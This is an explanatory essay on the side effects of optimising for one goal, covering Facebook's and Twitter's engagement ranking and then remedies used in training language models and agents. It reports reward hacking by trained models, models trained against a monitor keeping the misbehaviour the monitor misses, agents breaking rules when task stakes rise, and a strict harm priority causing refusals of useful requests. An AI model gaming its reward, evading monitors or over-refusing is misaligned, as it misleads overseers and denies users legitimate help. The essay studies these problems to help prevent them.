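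#### Facebook's reply

Facebook accused the Wall Street Journal, which published Hagey and Horwitz's report, of taking a one-sided view in other articles from the same series. Facebook's fullest defence of the 2018 change is a staff memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. The memo mainly argues that a ranking change on one platform can't explain the divisions in society. Political polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, and has fallen in some countries where many people use social media. The memo also defends the research on well-being that led to the change.

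These are reasonable points about polarisation, but the company's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded angry and misleading posts. That claim can be true even if Facebook had little effect on how divided Americans are. The memo contains a partial concession on this point, that users became more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. If so, some of the anger may predate 2018, and a before-and-after comparison would need to allow for that.

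#### What the leaked documents can establish

Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee alarmed by the company's choices, copied thousands of pages before she left. Someone looking for evidence of harm tends to find more of it than a random sample would contain. When Gizmodo published some of the files, it left out two parts of an internal series on MSI because they contained sensitive information. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, call the record unfiltered but fragmented, and note that employees sometimes disagreed with each other in the comments.

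Reports based on the leak also differ on details. Hagey and Horwitz report that an event reply counted for 30 points, twice Metz's figure. They also report that time spent on Facebook fell after the change, while according to an internal note cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on the site, or if the documents cover different periods.

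The parties' complaints are weaker evidence than the tests on reshares. A party that has turned negative has an interest in blaming the algorithm, and politics may have become nastier anyway. One research firm counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence. The 2018 change also did not help all partisan publishers. Traffic to the right-wing site Breitbart fell by 46% in the first half of the year, compared with 12% for ABC News.

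Facebook's leaked plan *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* came close to a test that would separate the causes. It proposed a month-long trial in countries at risk of violence. Three groups of users would each get a different change: slowing posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, demoting posts that had already been reshared several times in a chain, or removing the downstream-sharing prediction for posts on all subjects. A fourth group would get no change. With three test groups, the trial could have compared the changes with each other but couldn't have tested every combination. The plan contains no results.

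Outside researchers have had even less information. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes that relatively little is known about how a decade of changes affected the visibility of news on Facebook.

### Ranking by engagement on Twitter

Independent researchers got better evidence from Twitter (now X), because its users could switch between a ranked feed and one that showed the latest tweets from accounts they followed. In April 2023 the algorithm ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or linger on it for two minutes.

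For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users that February. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

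The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

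The algorithm selected angrier and more hostile tweets, and people thought worse of their political opponents after reading them. Readers also felt slightly happier, so the algorithm seems to have favoured strong emotions, especially anger. They liked its choices a little more overall, but its political choices less. Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so engagement and satisfaction diverged mainly on political tweets.

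Because each person rated both sets of tweets, differences between users can't explain these results. The latest tweets also came from accounts the participants had chosen, so the extra anger isn't just a result of following angry people. But comparing two whole feeds can't show which of the ten predictions added the anger, or whether adding them together made it worse.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and rating twenty tweets one by one isn't much like scrolling. The ratings also captured only immediate reactions. In a separate 2023 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how people felt about the other side. Neither study could measure how a ranking system affects what everyone writes, as with political parties on Facebook.

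#### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by users' preferences instead of engagement. They scored each of a person's twenty or so tweets 1 if she wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ones the engagement algorithm chose.

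The improvement had a side effect, because nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed like this could leave people calmer but less likely to hear from anyone they disagree with.

In another version, the researchers ranked tweets first by the reader's preference and broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. The preference score had only three common values, which produced many ties, so civility still made a real difference. The feed showed much less hostility than either of Twitter's feeds and didn't increase exposure to the reader's own side. However, nobody has used this feed. It only rearranged about twenty tweets per person, around half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, so a platform choosing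 from millions of tweets might get a different result.

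## Do extra goals, limits or priorities prevent side effects?

Milli and colleagues reduced hostility in their simulation by breaking ties in favour of civil tweets. This worked because they already knew that hostility was a problem and had a hostility rating for every tweet. Other remedies for side effects also depend on knowing something in advance.

| Remedy | What somebody has to know first |
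|---|---|
| Hold a trait constant | Which trait to protect, and how it varies with the goals |
| Judge by many metrics | Which outcomes to measure |
| Combine several reward models | That the models make different mistakes |
| Set a limit | An acceptable level, and a measure that tracks the outcome |
| Set a strict priority | Which goal should win every conflict |
| Penalise change in general | What would have happened otherwise, and how to compare changes |

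### Holding a trait constant

In the herd with three traits, selecting for yield and growth lowered fertility by 0.43 standard deviations per generation. A breeder can prevent this with a *restricted selection index*, whose weights make the predicted change in a chosen trait zero. Kempthorne and Nordskog developed this method from Hazel's ordinary index in *Restricted Selection Indices* (1959).

Equal weights of 1 on yield and growth pull fertility down by 0.4 and 0.3, so a weight of 0.7 on fertility cancels the fall. Before scaling, the changes are

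- yield: 1 + 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.02
- growth: 0.3 + 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.09
- fertility: −0.4 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0

The standard deviation of this index is √2.11, or 1.45. Dividing by it gives gains of 0.70 for yield and 0.75 for growth, compared with 0.81 for each before. The gain in yield shrinks more because yield has the stronger negative correlation with fertility.

The breeder may want fertility to rise, not just hold steady. Later indexes let her fix the ratio between gains. Itoh and Yamada proved that three of these indexes are equivalent, including one adapted from Kempthorne and Nordskog's. If she wanted one unit of fertility for every five of yield, she would gain 0.13 in fertility, 0.64 in yield and 0.71 in growth. The wider dairy indexes instead weight fertility by its value and let it fall if other gains are worth more.

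A restricted index holds fertility steady only if the breeder's estimate of G is accurate. If the true correlation between yield and fertility is −0.5 instead of −0.4, the same weights lower fertility by 0.07 per generation, or about 0.7 over ten generations. Selection can also change the correlations, so she has to keep estimating them.

Protecting one trait can also make an unrecorded one worse. Suppose a breeder doesn't record leg strength, which has correlations of −0.2 with yield, −0.2 with growth and −0.3 with fertility. Selecting for yield and growth alone lowers leg strength by 0.25 per generation. Selecting for fertility as well lowers it by 0.42, because fertility is also negatively correlated with leg strength.

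### Judging by many metrics

In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recommend using many metrics without combining them into a single score. For example, a technology company's hiring rates reveal little about how it treats people from under-represented groups unless we also know how many of them it promotes and how many leave. They also recommend combining metrics with first-hand accounts and involving the people a system affects most.

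One argument for using several metrics is that they are harder to game than one. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and used seven criteria instead, including quality of work and mentoring. A lawyer then gains less by padding her hours. But the firm still has to decide how much each criterion counts towards the bonus. A developer who wants to train a model on several metrics has the same problem, because reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each answer.

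When several metrics are used, people can also game each one, and sometimes all of them together. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-marking software that checks sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and whether verbs agree with their subjects. Computer-generated gibberish scored well because it had long sentences full of sophisticated words. Adding another measure of the same kind would have done little to prevent gaming, since none of them depended on whether the essay made sense.

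A set of metrics is more useful when some of them aren't targets. In the 2000s, English hospitals had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Some responded by keeping patients in queuing ambulances, or by putting stretchers in hallways and calling them beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been. The survey could reveal the problem partly because hospitals had less reason to manipulate it.

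### Combining several reward models

A developer can train several reward models for the same goal, called an *ensemble*, in the hope that an answer that exploits a mistake in one won't score well on the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining five models' scores, which are to use the average, use the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 9. The average is 3.4 and the lowest score is 2. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives −0.5, so an answer gets a low combined score if the models' scores for it differ widely.

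To imitate disagreement between human judges, the experimenters reversed 25% of the judgements used to train the reward models. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two more cautious rules didn't. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and a small penalty for drifting away from the original model removed the rest.

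Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using data from human judges. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then built reward models from them. They used these reward models to pick the best of many summaries written by a language model, and a larger reward model compared each pick with a summary the same language model wrote without any selection. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built from one pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble built from all five.

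Even the more varied ensemble encouraged unintended habits. As training for helpfulness went on, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads to answers very different from the examples that judges saw, and that all the reward models make the same errors on these answers.

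#### Errors that every judge shares

Averaging does little to remove mistakes that reward models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that disagreement between the models doesn't reveal them either. Suppose each judge's error is a part c that all the judges share plus a part u of its own, and these parts are unrelated. With J judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

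average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

If both parts have a variance of 0.5, the average of five judges has an error variance of 0.6, and their disagreement is 0.4. If the shared part had ten times the variance, the error variance would rise to 5.1 but the disagreement would stay at 0.4, so a developer who looked only at disagreement wouldn't notice the increase in error.

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify the shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates answers with lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really made answers one point better. The developer needs an outside check, such as human judgement or a program that verifies answers. Two checks with unrelated errors are better than one, because a single check's random errors can't be distinguished from errors the judges share.

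They also show that when errors don't have thick tails, the upper bound on the quality a developer can expect to lose by trusting the ensemble grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of candidate answers. Going from 16 candidates to 12,500 raises that bound by about 85%. Thick-tailed errors could make the loss much larger.

Pretraining several language models is also expensive. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three output layers did about as well as three separate reward models when scored with a larger gold model. But both versions used the same type of pretrained model, so this doesn't show that the cheaper version can replace the more varied ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

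### Limits and strict priorities

A limit stops an optimiser from trading away a protected outcome only as far as the measure of that outcome is accurate. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful and a filter catches four-fifths of them, so it flags 4% of all answers and misses the other 1% that are harmful. The developer then trains the model until the filter flags no more than 1% of answers.

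If training reduces both kinds of harmful answer equally, 1.25% of answers are still harmful. If it removes only the kind that the filter detects, 2% are still harmful. If harmful answers also help the model to complete its task, the undetected kind could become more common, and the limit would not prevent this. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found that penalising the misbehaviour a monitor detects can leave a model with the kind the monitor misses.

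Trust-anchored gating and constraints on combined reward models have the same weakness. Gating needs a reliable check of the main goal, and the constraints need a trustworthy way to find each proxy point. Adaptive weighting doesn't need a main goal, but it can favour a reward that deserves no weight.

Strict priorities, unlike limits, don't require anyone to choose an acceptable level, but somebody has to be sure that no gain on a lower goal could ever justify a loss on a higher one. That is hard to accept when the losses are tiny. Suppose a developer ranks avoiding harm strictly above being helpful. If refusing a request has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm and answering it has a two-in-a-billion chance, the model refuses, however useful the answer would be. A limit on the chance of harm, such as one in a million, would let it answer.

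### Penalising change in general

Limits and priorities protect only the outcomes that people remember to list. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2019) and Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli (2020) proposed ways to penalise unintended side effects without naming each one. Broadly, an agent should lose reward for changing its surroundings more than its task requires.

Suppose a robot earns 20 points for fetching feed across a farmyard and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 4 steps but knocks over a pail of milk, and a detour takes 8. Without a penalty for side effects, the robot earns 16 points by the direct route and 12 by the detour. Suppose a penalty then subtracts p points for each unit of change, where moving the feed is one unit and spilling the milk is another. The robot now earns 16 − 2p by the direct route, 12 − p by the detour, and nothing by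 staying still.

The robot takes the detour only if p is between 4 and 12. With a smaller penalty it spills the milk, and with a larger one it doesn't fetch the feed. Whoever set the penalty didn't have to mention the pail, but did have to choose p and decide how to count changes. Here, a spilled pail counted as much as a moved sack, and ants crushed on the way didn't count.

#### Change compared with what?

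The penalty also needs a baseline, a state of the world to measure change against. If the baseline is the farmyard as it was at the start, the robot can reduce its penalty by closing a gate that a worker has opened to let the cows in.

We can solve that problem by comparing the yard with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, because the worker would have opened the gate anyway. But this comparison creates another problem if the robot's job is to save a pail of milk that a cow is about to kick over. The milk would have spilled if the robot had done nothing, so after earning its reward for saving the pail, the robot could lower its penalty by tipping the pail over.

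The designer could instead compare each action with pausing for just that step. The pail is already safe by then, so tipping it over counts as a new change. But the cows may not get out through an unlatched gate until an hour later. To penalise the robot when it leaves the gate unlatched, the designer needs a forecast of each action's later effects.

The right baseline for a chatbot is even less clear, because a good answer is supposed to change what somebody knows or does. The closest common method penalises change in the model instead of in the world. It subtracts

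β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a β of 0.2, an answer that has become twice as probable loses about 0.14 points. The developer doesn't have to list any traits, because a large shift in any of them requires the probabilities to change.

This penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a β of 0.2 was enough to stop overoptimisation with a single reward model, but it noticeably reduced the quality of the answers. With the cautious ensembles, a β of 0.01 was enough, with almost no loss of quality. Eisenstein and colleagues also used this kind of penalty in reinforcement learning, but answers formatted as lists still became more common.

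### Fixed weights, learned trade-offs and prohibitions

Any finite penalty can fail if the reward for breaking a rule is large enough. Suppose the penalty for breaking a rule is 100 points, but somebody notices only 5% of violations. The expected penalty is 5 points, so breaking the rule increases the expected total reward whenever it adds more than 5 points to the task reward. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points only moves the threshold to 50. A developer can solve this by capping the task reward, but that is difficult when the reward is something like profit.

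Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study an agent that must either complete a task or follow a rule. With fixed weights, its chance of choosing the task is

1 / (1 + exp(θ_C u_C − θ_T u_T))

where u_T is how much is at stake in the task, u_C is how much is at stake in the rule, and θ_T and θ_C are their weights. If the task has any positive weight, this chance approaches 1 as u_T grows.

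In their main example, simulated people sometimes approve of breaking the rule, but never when u_C is 2 or more. The best fixed weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. When u_C is 2.5, an agent with these weights breaks the rule 0.5% of the time if u_T is 1, 29% if u_T is 3 and over 99% if u_T is 6. Giving the task no weight would avoid this, but the agent would then choose the task no more than half the time, even when people nearly always want it done.

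#### Learning from approval

The alternative that Brennan and colleagues call a *learned policy* counts how often people have rewarded the task in each situation. If they have rewarded it k times out of n, the agent chooses the task with probability

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

where α and β (a different β from the one above) set its behaviour before it has any experience. With both at 1, an agent that has met a situation ten times and never received a reward for the task chooses it 1/12 of the time, or about 8%. The size of the task's reward doesn't appear in the formula, so raising it can't tempt the agent.

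They justify matching people's approval in this way with a model of selection. Many copies of an agent face the same situation, and only those that take the action people reward that time get copied. If people reward the task 80% of the time, the population grows fastest when 80% of its copies choose the task. A population that always chose the task would die out the first time people rewarded following the rule. But each copy does worse by matching, because it earns a reward 68% of the time instead of the 80% it would get by always choosing the task. A developer may not want matching either, since a model that breaks a rule in 20% of cases isn't obviously a good response to people who disagree about the rule.

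An agent can also unlearn a policy of following a rule. Suppose it meets a situation 100 times among people who never reward the task, then enters a training environment that always rewards it. After 100 more encounters, the agent is as likely to choose the task as to follow the rule, but it will probably first break the rule within 12. If it moves 10% of the way towards each new result instead of weighting all results equally, it reaches even odds within seven encounters, however long it spent among people.

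#### Ruling an action out

A *prohibition* removes the action, so later training can't bring it back. In the next table, α is 1, and β sets how strongly the agent expects, before it has any experience, that people will reward the rule. Each figure covers 139 encounters with one situation.

| Agent | Average violations by one copy, if the rule is right | 100 copies survive, if one violation ends the deployment | 100 copies survive, if the rule is wrong 5% of the time |
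|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| β = 100 | 0.87 | Under 0.01% | 31% |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

Brennan and colleagues conclude that a prohibition makes sense when the designer is sure of the rule, especially if one violation would be disastrous, and that otherwise the agent should learn. The last column exaggerates the harm of a mistaken prohibition, because it assumes that a deployment ends the first time every copy refuses something people wanted, whereas a real company would be more likely to get complaints. Brennan and colleagues accept that always following a rule that is occasionally wrong may be best if agents that wrongly refuse can still be copied.

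#### The small networks

They then trained small neural networks on the same problem. Some learned to predict which action people would reward, while others learned to repeat their own rewarded actions. Some trained on only the newest example at each update, while others also trained on their whole history.

After training with people, the networks were rewarded only for the task. Among the networks that predicted rewards, the one that kept training on past examples broke rules 12% of the time after about 21 encounters with each situation. Those that trained only on the newest examples broke them over 97% of the time after three or four encounters. This is fairly good evidence that memory matters in this set-up.

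The networks that repeated their rewarded actions learned in a way closer to how developers use reinforcement learning on language models, and their results are more worrying. With u_C at 2.5, they never broke the rule when the stakes were within the training range. When u_T rose to 6, twice the highest value in training, they chose the task 69% of the time with their full history and 83% without it. Two of the networks that predicted rewards chose the task only 8% or 9% of the time. A third, which also received a signal marking the situations where people never reward the task, chose it 43% of the time.

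These networks mostly received just two numbers, one for the stakes of the task and one for the stakes of the rule. A language model has to work out from a conversation that a rule applies, and may miss this when the wording is unfamiliar. The networks also couldn't ask for clarification, deceive the people judging them or exploit a faulty reward model. Brennan and colleagues say the experiments don't establish how deployed language models behave, and they propose testing one.

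### Is a single reward enough?

These results bear on an older dispute about whether one number can be an adequate reward. According to Brennan and colleagues, David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that a single reward could be a sufficient basis for intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues emphasised in 2022 that even if a single number can represent the behaviour people want, they may need to know the right trade-offs before they can write it down.

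Silver's side can point out that a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Recall the three versions of a model that scored 9 and 1, 4 and 4, and 1 and 9 for helpfulness and safety. No weights select the balanced version, but a reward equal to the lower of the two scores does. The learned policy is another example, because a program can run it with a single score for each action, calculated from the counts. Its advantage comes from adjusting the trade-off to each situation, and keeping the goals separate isn't necessary for that. (A strict priority is an exception. If two measures can each take any value in a range, no single number can represent a strict priority between them, though one can if each has only a limited number of levels.)

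Vamplew's side has the better practical argument. A developer can use the lower of two scores as the reward only if she already knows that she wants balance. If she keeps the scores separate, she can compare several models before deciding, and choose again if her priorities change. She can also see which goal has suffered, whereas a combined score may rise while accuracy falls. The two positions are compatible, since a suitable single reward may exist even if nobody knows what it is.

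### Monitoring traits during training

A developer can also measure untargeted traits without adding them to the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues detected lists by searching each answer for a simple text pattern, and measured copying by finding the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its source. These measures take almost no extra computation once a model has written its answers. Comparing them with the same measures in the human data showed how much training had changed the model's answers.

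The computing time depends on how many answers the developer samples. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, generating 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them with the proxy and gold models took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor. At the same rate, one answer per prompt would take less than four minutes in total. The model had only 1.4 billion parameters, so a large one would take much longer to check. Human judgement is more expensive still, and traits such as sycophancy are harder to detect than lists.

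Small samples miss rare behaviour. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Tracking more traits also produces more false alarms. With 100 unrelated traits and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a developer should expect about five false alarms at every check, and she needs a second sample to tell them from real side effects.

She then has to decide what to do about a real change. If she penalises lists, the model may start writing lists in a form that her text pattern misses, and she loses a useful measure. She could instead use the measure only to choose between saved versions of the model. This still favours versions that score well on the measure, but choosing one of ten versions is much weaker selection than thousands of training updates would be.

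Somebody also has to think of a trait before anyone can track it. Eisenstein and colleagues found their five examples of reward hacking by hand and only then plotted them. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can know in advance which metrics would capture users' experience, because nobody can predict all of it. He recommends combining metrics with research that lets users speak for themselves. Reading is slow, but somebody who reads a hundred answers from each saved version of a model would probably notice if half of them had turned into lists, even if nobody had thought to count lists.
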